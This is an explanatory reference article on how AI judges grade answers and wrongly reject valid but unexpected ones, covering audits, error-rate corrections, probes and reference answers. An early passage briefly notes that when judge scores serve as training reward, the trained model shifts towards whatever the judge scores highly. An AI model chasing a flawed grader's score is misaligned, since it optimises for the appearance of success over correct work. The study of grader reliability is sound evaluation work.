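# What to give an AI judge so that it does not mark down valid but unexpected answers

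## How an AI judge grades, and how a valid answer gets marked wrong

An AI judge is a language model that grades an answer written by a person or another model. It receives the question, the answer and an instruction, usually with other material to guide the grading. It returns a verdict, which may be correct or incorrect, a number of marks, or a choice between two answers. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. People use AI judges mostly because human graders are slow and expensive, and older automatic methods, which compare strings of characters, grade free prose poorly.

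Most AI judges are used on benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models. The judge typically decides whether a model's reply agrees with a stored answer. Judges are also used in education. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and machines grade written law answers, finds the evidence good enough to use judges for practice feedback and benchmarks, but recommends that they assist rather than replace the examiner when a student's credit is at stake. In training, a judge's scores can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, as the survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes, so the model being trained shifts towards whatever the judge scores highly. In oversight, one model reads another's written reasoning and flags errors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in this role on physics problems.

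When an AI judge rejects a valid answer, a benchmark understates what a model can do, a student loses a mark, or a training run steers a model away from a correct answer.

### One question, graded three ways

A one-mark question in a design and technology paper for the GCSE, the exam that pupils in England take at about sixteen, asked candidates to name a hardwood commonly used to make children's toys. The scoring guide, which British exam boards call a mark scheme, gave only one answer, beech. In *Improving the Quality of GCSE Assessment*, Pollitt, Ahmed and colleagues (2008) asked whether beech was the only wood that fits. They found a web document from the British Toy and Hobby Association, written for GCSE students who had chosen to design a toy, that recommends beech, elm and cherry.

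Suppose a candidate writes "elm". The grade depends on the judge's grounding, which is anything the judge can use for grading besides the question and the answer.

In reference-anchored grading, the judge compares the answer with one or more answers known or believed to be correct. Here the reference is "beech", so the answer "elm" gets no points. The judge might be able to identify elm as a hardwood, but its instructions often forbid it to use that knowledge. One prompt in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reads: "Do not re-solve the question or challenge the reference." A prompt can also allow answers that differ from the reference. The judge in *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German law cases, receives a model solution, but its prompt tells it to give comparable points to a defensible alternative that fits the facts and is soundly argued.

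Evidence-anchored grading gives the judge facts, sources, test runs or proofs that do not presuppose one particular answer. Given the toy association's document, the judge finds elm on the list and awards the mark. But evidence can also be incomplete. Toymakers also use maple, which the document does not list, so a candidate who writes "maple" does no better with this document than with the original guide, at least if the judge treats unlisted woods as wrong.

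In criteria-only grading, the judge gets a description of what a good answer must do, but no reference answer or outside evidence. Here, the answer must name a hardwood that toymakers commonly use. A prompt in *Do I Really Know?* (2026) works this way. It supplies only the question and the response, and the judge must label the response correct, incorrect or refusal. Elm will probably pass, and maple may too. But the verdict depends on the model's knowledge of timber, so a wood that the model wrongly classifies as a hardwood will also pass.

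### Two errors, and why they trade against each other

Pollitt and Ahmed's group wrote that a scoring guide should ensure students get credit "when, and only when" they show evidence of what the exam is testing. A judge can fail to do this in two ways. A false rejection is a correct answer that the judge marks wrong or marks down, and a false acceptance is a wrong answer that gets credit. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, calls these "false negative" and "false positive", while work on exam marking tends to call them under-crediting and over-crediting. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) define similar errors for judges that give scores between 0 and 1. Their strict error is the average shortfall from full marks on correct answers, and their lenient error is the average score that wrong answers receive.

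Whether an AI judge more often rejects correct answers or accepts wrong ones varies a great deal. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of question answering on statutes, human raters and the AI judge agreed on 88.3% of answers. Nearly all the disagreements were false rejections, which made up 10.8% of all answers, while false acceptances made up 0.9%. Since the raters had accepted only 72% of the answers, the judge rejected about one correct answer in seven. Often the rejected answers had the facts right but gave less detail than the judge required. In *SLMJury*, false acceptances were more common, at roughly 60 to 65% of the errors among its three best judges. The false rejections in competition mathematics included correct solutions with uncommon notation or non-standard derivations.

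Both errors can also occur in the same exam. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) had five models mark physics answers without a solution to consult. All five gave full marks on 13 questions where the human marker gave zero, and zero on 9 questions where the human gave full marks. Adding more judges would not have helped with any of these questions.

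Loosening a harsh grader makes it reject fewer correct answers, but it can also make it accept more wrong ones. Feng and colleagues tested this on 141 answers to factual questions, of which people had judged 115 correct and 26 wrong. Exact match, which requires the same wording as the reference, rejected 48 of the correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the wrong ones. A looser rule, which only requires the reference to appear somewhere in the answer, rejected 19 correct answers but accepted 2 wrong ones. Two out of 26 is weak evidence, but the trade-off is clearer in a later, larger sample. There, exact match had a strict error (rejecting correct answers) of 0.821 and a lenient error (accepting wrong ones) of 0.010, while BEM, a model trained to recognise equivalent answers, had 0.153 and 0.395.

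The toy question shows where the trade-off comes from. A grader given only the word "beech" can measure how close an answer is to "beech" and set a cut-off. Elm is a valid answer and pine, a softwood, is not, but they are about equally close to "beech", so a cut-off based on closeness alone will accept both or reject both. Moving the cut-off therefore trades wrongly rejecting elm for wrongly accepting pine. To reduce both errors, the grader needs a way to distinguish elm from pine, such as the association's list or sound knowledge of timber. The choice of grounding therefore matters more here than how generous the judge is told to be.

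### Outcome space

The beech guide left out part of what Pollitt and colleagues call a question's outcome space, which is the set of all possible answers to it, good and poor, including those nobody has yet given. They took the idea from Marton and Säljö's 1976 study of how students read an academic article, and extended it to short, tightly constrained exam questions. A marker with a scoring guide has to be able to evaluate every answer in that space, or at least every likely one.

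They divide possible answers by whether each is good or poor, whether the people who wrote the guide expected it, and whether any candidate wrote it. Answers that were neither expected nor written cause no problems, so they are left out, which leaves six subsets. The woods in the table are illustrations, apart from beech, elm and cherry.

| | Good answers | Poor answers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected and observed | "Beech", from a candidate who knew it | "Pine", if the examiner foresaw that some candidates would confuse softwoods with hardwoods |
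| Expected, not observed | A wood on the guide's list that no candidate names | A foreseen mistake that no candidate makes |
| Observed, not expected | "Elm" or "cherry" | "Plastic", from a candidate who misread the question |

The top row should be as large as possible and the other two small. An expected answer that never appears wastes some of the examiner's effort but does not harm the candidate. An unexpected poor answer suggests that the question did not work as intended, but a marker who doesn't find it in the guide will correctly give it zero. The bottom left cell contains good answers that candidates gave but the examiner did not expect. A marker who follows the guide will grade these answers unfairly, and they are the subject of this reference.

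Beech is about the simplest case there could be. The question calls for one word, and the guide still missed two of the three woods in a leaflet meant for the candidates. Pollitt's team went through 1,913 questions from five exam boards in geography, business studies, and design and technology, and most of them asked for something between a phrase and several sentences, where the space is far larger. (What kind of scoring guide suits which kind of question is a matter for a later section.)

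Human markers at least tend to notice when something is wrong. In *What comes first*, written for the exam board AQA, Oates (2023) explains that when a guide does not match its question, one marker may follow the guide literally and refuse a clearly correct answer, while another may accept the same answer as good enough. Oates calls both outcomes unfair, and also wants guides to leave room for points that the examiners never thought of. An AI judge faces the same choice, but under a prompt like the one in *JEV-as-a-Judge* it has instructions to follow the guide literally every time. Grading a model's answers adds a further difficulty, because nobody knows the output of a model released last month as well as examiners know the writing of sixteen-year-olds.

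### Kinds of unexpected answer

An AI judge can give a valid answer a zero because it is unexpected in any of several largely unrelated ways, and a remedy for one can be useless for another.

A valid answer is sometimes marked wrong because it gives the reference answer in another wording or format. One problem in PHYBench, a physics benchmark, asks for the tension in a rope around three balls on a smooth surface, with a fourth ball resting on top and each ball of weight P. The model GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), and the reference was (√6/18)P. Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's fraction by √6 gives the reference, but the benchmark's scoring program, which measures how far apart two formulas are as expressions, gave the answer zero. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the case from an audit in which physicists re-examined answers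 marked wrong on six benchmarks. A grader can avoid this mistake by testing whether the two expressions are equal, using algebra or putting in numbers. Language models seem fairly good at recognizing the same answer in a different format. In the audit, grader mistakes dominated on PHYBench and one other benchmark, both graded by rule-based programs. On a benchmark whose grader included an AI judge, only 3 of the 22 audited failures were grader mistakes, while 18 came from faulty questions or references.

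Elm is a different case because it is another correct answer. Testing whether it is equivalent to beech would still mark it wrong, since they are different woods. The judge can accept elm only if the guide lists more correct answers or the judge has evidence or knowledge about woods.

A judge may mark a number wrong even though it is within tolerance. The grading instructions of *SimpleVQA* (2025), a benchmark of factual questions about images, list 3518, 3518.1 and 3518.17 as answers that should all count as correct. A judge cannot tell from a reference figure alone how close an answer must be, because a difference of a tenth of a unit may be negligible in the height of a mountain but critical in a dose. Someone has to set the tolerance and write it down before grading starts.

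A valid answer that takes an unexpected approach can be marked wrong even when the judge is only a set of tests. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real software repairs in which hidden tests decide whether a fix works. One task asked for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but the task never mentions that name, so a working repair that used a different one failed before the tests had checked what it did. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not reliably solve. In 35.5% of them, the tests enforced details of this sort. Tests are meant to favour no particular answer, but these were built around one programmer's solution, so they acted as a reference answer. The remedy is to test what the program does, but this is hard in practice.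 OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* because it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, some of them again by overly strict tests.

A defensible minority view is harder to grade because experts disagree about the right answer. Under German examination law, Nagl explains, an examiner may not mark a defensible solution wrong if the candidate has argued it consistently and with weighty reasons, though a weakly argued one may earn fewer marks. It is not clear that AI judges are as tolerant. In a Thai bar-exam study that Nagl reviews, three examiners disagreed about how to grade where the regulations gave no rule. Of 26 AI judges, 22 scored in or near the majority reading, and none reproduced the minority one, which was also defensible. This evidence is indirect, because the disagreement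 was between examiners grading the same answer, not between a candidate and the key, but it gives little reason to trust AI judges with minority views.

Sometimes a valid answer is marked wrong even though it isn't a minority view. Yeadon and colleagues came across a question on metal fatigue that requires assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The reference assumed ten million, and a model that assumed one million, an equally standard choice, was marked wrong. They dropped the question. A guide can handle both minority views and equally standard choices by crediting the argument, or by accepting any recognised assumption that the answer states and keeps to.

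Finally, an answer can be better than the reference. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists, each with the contributor's own solution. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have got several of them wrong. When the team went back to the contributors, the errors turned out to be in the human solutions. The corrected solutions all agreed with the model, which finished with 49 out of 50. Bad references also occur in problems that are not at the edge of research. Yeadon's group examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used benchmark, and found 16 whose reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible.

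When the reference answer is wrong, a tolerance, synonym list or equivalence test doesn't help, and a judge told not to challenge the reference will mark every correct answer wrong. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, has scoring rules for this problem. When an answer and the reference disagree, the graders check both against the conditions stated in the question. If they suspect the reference is wrong, they investigate before counting the model's answer as an error, and they apply the same decision to every model.

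## Measuring how many valid answers a judge rejects

People usually test an AI judge by grading a sample of the same answers themselves and counting how often the judge agrees with them. A judge can do very well on this test while rejecting every valid but unexpected answer. Suppose 30 answers in a sample of 1,000 are valid but unexpected. A judge that rejects all 30 and grades the rest correctly agrees with the human graders 97% of the time.

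A judge can agree with human labels 100% of the time and still reject valid answers, if the labels come from the same reference list that the judge uses. EVOUNA is a public collection of answers that five AI systems gave to general-knowledge questions, each labelled by whether it agrees with the reference answers. One question asks for the largest city in Ohio. The references name Cleveland, which Columbus has since overtaken, and an AI judge that was given only the references gave "Columbus" no credit. Feng and colleagues had people check the facts behind a sample of EVOUNA answers. They estimated that about 30% of the answers labelled incorrect are factually correct, while only about 4% of those labelled correct are factually wrong. In their sample, a judge that reproduced EVOUNA's labels perfectly would reject more than a fifth of the correct answers.

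### An audit, step by step

The same study has an audit design that others can copy. The team drew 998 EVOUNA answers, one per question, split almost evenly across AI systems, two question sets and EVOUNA labels. The even split by label matters because a random sample from a good model would contain few answers rejected on the basis of the references, and most false rejections are among those.

All the graders then scored all 998 answers. The team sealed the scores and the analysis code before anyone labelled an answer, because otherwise it is too easy to adjust the judge, or the definition of an error, after seeing which answers the judge got wrong.

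The team had the budget to label 400 answers. It chose all 167 answers on which its own grader, FactForm, disagreed with at least one of three AI judges that were given only the references. It drew the other 233 at random from the remaining 831. Two graders counted as disagreeing if their scores were at least 0.25 apart or on opposite sides of 0.5, or if one gave no score.

The random sample of agreements is there to catch errors that graders share because their references have the same gap. If they all reject "elm" because the guide lists only beech, an audit that labels only the disagreements never checks elm and counts the shared error as a success. Medical researchers have evaluated diagnostic tests this way, and a review of their methods, *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, notes that it gives biased estimates.

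Two annotators independently labelled each of the 400 answers. They saw the question and the answer but not the reference or the graders' scores, and they looked up the facts themselves and recorded a source. They could also label an answer as an abstention or as impossible to decide. A third person settled the 44 disagreements, also without seeing the scores. This left 272 correct answers, 112 incorrect ones and 16 that were neither. The two annotators reported spending about 18 hours in total on these short factual questions. Legal essays or physics derivations would take far longer and need experts.

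The 400 answers are deliberately unrepresentative, so the next step is to weight each one by the inverse of its chance of selection. A disagreement had a 100% chance and counts once. An agreement had a chance of 233 in 831, so it counts as about 3.6 answers. Suppose, as an invented example, that people find 100 correct answers among the disagreements, of which the judge rejected 60, and 180 among the sampled agreements, of which it rejected 9. The false rejection rate is 69 out of 280, or 25%, without weights, and about 92 out of 742, or 12%, with them. If people had labelled only the disagreements and assumed the judge was right about the rest, they would have estimated about 8%. In the real study, the best of the eight comparison graders had an average of the two error rates of 0.112 with weights, while none scored below 0.225 without them.

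The audit should report false rejections and false acceptances separately. The AI judge that gave a plain correct-or-incorrect verdict against the reference list rejected 19.8% of the correct answers (strict error) and accepted 2.7% of the wrong ones (lenient error).

### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

These two rates are enough to work out how far off a benchmark score is. Suppose a judge has a false rejection rate of 20% and a false acceptance rate of 3%, and a model answers 60% of the questions correctly. The judge passes 80% of the correct answers, which adds 48 points, and 3% of the wrong ones, which adds 1.2, so the model scores 49.2%. With the same judge, a model that answers 95% correctly scores 76.2%. The judge lowers the weaker model's score by about 11 points and the stronger model's by about 19, which shrinks the gap between them from 35 points to 27.

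In general, let t be the true share of correct answers, m the share that the judge marks correct, r the false rejection rate and a the false acceptance rate. Then

m = t(1 − r) + (1 − t)a = a + t(1 − a − r)

and solving for t gives

t = (m − a) / (1 − a − r)

or, in words, the measured rate minus false acceptances, divided by one minus both error rates. For the weaker model this is (0.492 − 0.03) / 0.77, which is 0.60 again. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges. They also show that the raw score is too high for weak models and too low for strong ones, with the crossover at a / (a + r). For the judge above, that is 13%, so it understates nearly every model anyone would want to test. A judge with 30%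 false acceptances and 10% false rejections has its crossover at 75%, and flatters every model below that.

The denominator, 1 − a − r, is known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes correct and wrong answers equally often. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that the formula breaks down at 0. The verdicts then contain no information that a correction could recover.

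J is also better than raw agreement for choosing between judges. Suppose 90% of the answers in a test are correct. A judge that accepts everything agrees with the human graders 90% of the time. A judge that rejects 15% of the correct answers and accepts 5% of the wrong ones agrees only 86% of the time, although it is more useful. J is 0 for the first judge and 0.80 for the second. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument against accuracy, precision and F1, which all depend on the proportion of answers that are correct. However, J weights both errors equally, so r itself is a better measure for someone who cares mostly about valid unexpected answers.

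A corrected score is only as precise as the audit behind it. Lee and colleagues approximate its variance as

[ m(1 − m)/N + (1 − t)² · a(1 − a)/W + t² · r(1 − r)/C ] / (1 − a − r)²

where N is the number of answers that the judge graded, and W and C are the numbers of wrong and correct answers that people labelled. A bigger benchmark shrinks only the N term. For the model that is right 95% of the time, and an audit with 200 correct answers, the 95% interval is about 7 points either way even if the benchmark is infinitely long. Almost all of that comes from uncertainty about r, so for a strong model the labelling budget should go mainly to correct answers. Lee's group suggests labelling about ten answers of each kind first and then deciding how to split the rest. (The formula assumes simple random samples of correct and wrong answers. After a weighted audit it is safer to get the interval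 by resampling the labelled answers within each sampling group, as Feng's team did.)

### When the correction makes a comparison worse

Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them to compare two models would save a lot of labelling. Lee and colleagues show that this works, even if the new answers differ from those in the audit, provided the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct. This assumption is doubtful for valid but unexpected answers, since some models give unusual answers more often than others.

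Correcting every model's score with the same average false rejection rate can widen a false gap between equally good models. Suppose two models are both right 80% of the time, and the judge accepts 3% of their wrong answers. The judge rejects 10% of the correct answers from the first model, which writes conventional answers, and 30% from the second, which takes unusual routes. They score 72.6% and 56.6%. If the evaluator corrects both scores using the 3% false acceptance rate and the average false rejection rate of 20%, they become 90.4% and 69.6%, and the gap grows from 16 points to 21.

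Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same thing with real models on the biology questions of the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma 3 was ahead of Qwen 2.5 by 4.8 points, but the raw verdicts of two AI judges put Gemma 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correction with shared error rates widened those gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with 95% intervals far from zero. Both judges were much better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma's. For one of them, J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's, and dividing by a J that small magnifies any mistake in the error rates.

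Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but for one judge the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. A method called PPI++ did better. It starts from the human labels on each model's own answers and uses the judge's verdicts on the remaining answers only to refine that estimate, so a poor judge distorts the result less. PPI++ put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points rather than 4.8.

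Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between them, with confidence intervals. A clear difference is a reason not to use the same error rates for both models, but doing so may still be unsafe when no clear difference appears. In mathematics the two models were almost tied and the intervals for the difference in J included zero, yet the correction with shared error rates still put Gemma clearly behind. J can also be the same for two models when the judge's error rates on them differ. A judge with a 20% false rejection rate and a 3% false acceptance rate on one model's answers, and the reverse on another's, has a J of 0.77 on both. It is better to compare the two error rates separately, using labelled answers from every model being compared. If there is no money for that, it is more honest to make a weaker claim.

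### How false rejections can reverse a decision

A harsh grader distorts more than scores. Feng and colleagues' pilot concerned a choice that developers make after grading. A model can output a probability that its answer is correct, and an application can then withhold answers below some threshold. These probabilities are often unreliable, so developers compare several confidence rules, such as using the raw number, an adjusted version of it, or one constant for every answer. They keep the rule with the lowest Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong).

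The team fitted and chose rules using exact-match labels, then tested the chosen rules on 141 other answers. The rules beat raw confidence by 0.239 Brier points when scored by exact match, but were 0.103 points worse when the same predictions were scored by human labels (95% interval 0.033 to 0.166). At a threshold of 0.8, for every 100 answers, an application using the rules would have let through 57.4 fewer correct answers than one using raw confidence, and only 7.8 fewer wrong ones.

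A short piece of algebra explains the reversal. Suppose rule A gives an answer confidence p and rule B gives it q. If the label is y, the difference between their squared errors is

(p − y)² − (q − y)² = p² − q² − 2y(p − q)

If we replace the true label y with a grader's score s, only the last term changes, so the comparison shifts by −2(p − q)(s − y). A grading error therefore affects the comparison in proportion to how much the two rules disagree about that answer, and has no effect where they agree.

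In the pilot, exact match marked wrong a correct answer that had a raw confidence of 1.00 and an adjusted confidence of 0.72. Scoring this answer 0 instead of its true label of 1 shifts the comparison by −2 × (−0.28) × (−1) = −0.56, in favour of the adjusted rule. Every false rejection favours whichever rule was less confident. Exact match made no false acceptances on these answers, so all its errors favoured the less confident rule. A grader with as many errors might have done no harm if they had gone in both directions or occurred on answers where the rules agree. Averaging repeated runs of a judge would not help if it makes the same mistake every time.

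The reversal was weaker in a repeat on new questions, where the chosen rule was only 0.017 worse by human labels, with an interval that included zero. The algebra proves that false rejections can reverse a decision, but how often they reverse real decisions is uncertain.

### Probes with known outcomes

A probe is an answer written so that the right grade follows from how it was made. Probes can find some kinds of false rejection with less work than an audit, which needs people to label answers. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 correct mathematics answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or writing a fraction differently. Any rejection of a rewritten answer is therefore known to be a grader error without anyone checking it.

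Xin ran the probes on four rule-based programs that check mathematics answers in benchmarks and in training, collecting 307,420 verdicts. The programs accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent answers. For one of them, 93% of the failures came from spaces and punctuation. Xin also changed answers by one to make probes that the programs should reject. A program with a tolerance of one part in ten thousand rejected all of these below 10,000 and accepted all of them from 10,000 up, a threshold that an average error rate would not have revealed.

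These figures don't apply to AI judges, which handle formatting better, but the method does. Nagl proposes probes for judges of written law answers and wants examiners to decide, before running them, how much the score may change. The table shows probes of this kind for an invented exam question, why beech suits children's toys, and the answer "It has a close grain, so it does not splinter". The equivalent value comes from a different question, about the length of a shelf.

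| Probe | Changed answer | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "The grain is tight, so children don't get splinters" | Keeps its credit |
| Defensible alternative | "It is hard, so it survives rough play" | Keeps its credit |
| Equivalent value | "0.5 m" in place of "50 cm" | Keeps its credit |
| Decisive reason removed | "It is a good wood for toys" | Loses its credit |

The last row is essential, because a judge that accepts everything would also pass the tests in the other three. Nagl adds some easy checks. An empty answer, an off-topic answer and a copy of the question should score near zero, and the reference solution should score high. A harder probe covers follow-on errors, which are later steps that are wrong only because they build on an earlier mistake. The tester changes an early step and keeps the later ones consistent with it. The judge may then deduct only what the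 examiner's rule allows, but it must still catch a new mistake in a later step. In Nagl's review, no automatic grader of legal answers had yet been tested with an alternative path or a follow-on error.

Audits and probes should count missing verdicts separately from rejections. One of Xin's programs gave no verdict on 12.7% of the equivalent answers and was right on all the others, so it needs a better parser rather than a looser standard. AI judges also sometimes decline to grade. In Feng's development data, 79 to 89% of the answers that received "cannot judge" were correct, though the groups were small. An evaluator who leaves these answers out may overestimate how often the judge accepts correct answers.

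Probes cannot replace the audit, because they cover only the variations that somebody thought of and don't show how often such answers occur in real work. A probe that uses a defensible alternative also needs an expert to confirm that the answer is defensible, whereas one that only changes a full stop does not. The valid unexpected answers that an audit finds make good new probes, and an evaluator can reuse them as seeded answers to check whether the judge's standard has changed.

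### When the human labels are noisy

These measurements treat the human labels as correct, but annotators make mistakes too. In an audit of 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, if annotators mistakenly label 5 of the wrong answers correct, a perfect judge will appear to have rejected 5 of 105 correct answers, a false rejection rate of nearly 5%.

Feng's two annotators had a kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.85 on the randomly chosen answers but only 0.50 on those where the graders had disagreed, so the labels are least reliable on the answers that an audit oversamples. The simplest check is to recalculate the results with each annotator's labels. For the correct-or-incorrect judge, the average of the two error rates rose from 0.112 to 0.126 with one annotator's labels and 0.128 with the other's, which did not change any conclusion.

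People disagree more on longer answers. Nagl describes a German mock law exam in which 15 or 16 markers graded each script on an 18-point scale, and the highest and lowest marks for a script were 6.47 points apart on average. In another study, 17 American law professors graded the same essays, and the reliability was 0.58 for a single professor but 0.96 for the average of all 17. Averaging the grades of several independent graders is therefore well worth the money. The graders also need to work without seeing each other's grades, because second graders who see the first grade tend to agree with it.

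Averaging helps with carelessness, but some answers deserve more than one grade. For *A study of hard-to-mark responses*, Morin, Black and colleagues had experienced examiners discuss 120 biology and English exam answers that had received conflicting marks. Some of the conflicts came from errors, such as a misread word or a clear misuse of the scoring guide. Others arose because the candidate's meaning was unclear, the most common reason in biology, or because the guide was too vague about what counted as good, the most common in English. In those cases more than one mark may be legitimate. All the answers came from scripts whose marks schools had challenged, so the study doesn't show how common such answers are in general.

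An audit that forces a single label onto such answers can pick the wrong judge. If people and a judge both think an answer could reasonably pass or fail, but the people choose pass and the judge chooses fail, the audit records an error where there is no real disagreement. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, prove that the forced choices do not contain enough information to correct this afterwards. They propose letting raters mark every grade they find reasonable. In a task on toxic comments, the judge that did best by this measure came second to last with forced labels. Across 11 tasks and 9 models, the published version of the paper finds that forced labels can lead to choosing a judge that performs up to 31% worse.

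The paper uses the set of reasonable grades to decide which judge is better, so someone who believes every answer has exactly one right grade need not accept the result. Its tasks were also mostly ratings of qualities such as toxicity and relevance, not exam marking. Still, the argument seems right for answers with several defensible grades, and acting on it takes little effort. The risk is that tired raters will choose "either is fine" to avoid deciding, which would hide real false rejections.

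An auditor can limit that risk by asking for a reason whenever a rater accepts more than one grade. A rejection counts as a clear false rejection only if the raters agree that the answer had to pass. Answers that could reasonably pass or fail go in a separate group, and the auditor calculates the false rejection rate twice, once without those answers and once counting those answers as correct. If the two rates are far apart, the scoring guide needs to specify how to grade those answers before anyone tunes the judge.

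## Giving the judge a reference answer

The main reason to give a judge a reference answer is that the judge may not be able to answer the question correctly itself. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) measured how much this matters. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each. One is about how a two-year lease on some telephones affects the first year's accounts, and its worked reference answer is an accrued expense of $4,875. The team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark whose references GPT-4 had written. Fifteen of those 40 references were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning, so the team corrected them before using them.

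Six models answered all 200 questions, and human graders labelled each of the 1,200 answers three times. Five of the models then acted as judges. The graders had labelled the judges' own answers too, so the team could separate the questions a judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong. The table gives each judge's agreement with the human graders as kappa, the chance-corrected measure used above.

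| Judge | Judge had answered correctly: no reference | Same, human reference | Judge had answered wrongly: no reference | Same, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference answer, every judge graded at close to chance on questions it had itself answered incorrectly. A human reference fixed most of this, reducing both false rejections and false acceptances. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, graded better with a human reference than GPT-4o did without one. These judges date from 2024, and current models can answer many more such questions, but any judge will still be unable to answer some.

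Knowledge does seem to matter, although a bias towards the verdict "correct" could also produce the gap. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found this bias in eleven judges, which passed 11 to 22 percentage points more answers than they should have on a set of hard multiple-choice questions. The bias causes the most wrong verdicts on questions the judge itself gets wrong, because other models tend to get those wrong too. With a control for whether the answer was correct, the link between answering a question and judging it well was weak, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.29. But Krumdick's group also had judges choose between one correct and one wrong answer, where a habit of saying "correct" is no help. GPT-4o's kappa still fell from 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly to 0.30 on the others. With a human reference, the two figures were 0.92 and 0.83.

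The reference has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' overall kappa was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers, which people had checked, and the margins of error overlap. Kappa fell to 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a subtly wrong one. With a reference taken from an unrelated question it was 0.50, no worse than with none. It is therefore reasonable to save money by having a model draft the references, as long as an expert checks them.

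This experiment provides less evidence about valid but unexpected answers. The professionals wrote questions with unambiguous answers. The human graders also saw the same reference as the judge, so agreement between the graders and the judge could hide false rejections, as it did with the EVOUNA labels.

### What a correct solution did for correct answers

*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, from Durham University, used newer judges and examined correct and wrong answers separately. Of its 1,151 short questions, 350 came from GCSE papers, 370 from A-level papers (which pupils sit at about eighteen) and 431 from university textbooks. GPT-3.5, an old and fairly weak model, answered them all. Three people marked the answers, and the judges were compared against their majority mark.

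Five judges marked every answer under three conditions: with no solution, with the correct solution, and with a false one. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced the false solutions by making a simple change to each correct one, such as flipping a sign, doubling the main number or changing it by a factor of ten. The table shows the average error as a share of the available marks.

| Judge | No solution | Correct solution | False solution |
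|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 |
| Average mark of the five | 0.127 | 0.083 | 0.316 |

For comparison, the human markers differed from their own majority by 0.051.

The correct solution helped every judge, but it made their average mark more accurate only on answers that people had given less than full marks. On the 652 answers that people gave full marks, the error of the average mark was 0.079 without the solution and 0.084 with it. The overall error fell from 0.127 to 0.083, so the error on the other 499 answers must have dropped from about 0.19 to about 0.08.

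The unanimous errors mentioned earlier show the same pattern. When the judges had the solution, the number of answers that deserved zero but got full marks from all five judges fell from 13 to 2. But the number that deserved full marks and got zero from all five rose from 9 to 12.

Seeing the solution helps a judge catch wrong answers. One question asks for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. GPT-3.5 left out air pressure and gave about 4.2 million newtons, where the solution is 28 million. Without the solution, all five judges accepted its answer. The solution is less help in recognising correct answers, because one acceptable figure or phrasing does little to show how far an answer may depart from it. Asked how much longer a 100-metre pitch is than a 100-yard one, GPT-3.5 gave 9.361 yards, the textbook gives 9.4, and all five judges awarded zero. They also rejected reasonable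 estimates, such as the number of books that would fit in a library, and sound explanations in unexpected wording.

The rise from 9 to 12 is weak evidence, however. Even if the original nine cases all recurred, three changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in four. The fall from 13 to 2 is too large to explain this way. The instructions also differed, because only judges with a solution were told to be "strict about what earns credit". Those judges were also told to credit an alternative method if it was "clearly correct", so they were allowed to depart from the solution despite the call for strictness. The study can't separate the effect of the solution from the effect of that call. It supports the claim that a correct solution did not help correct answers, but not the stronger claim that it harmed them.

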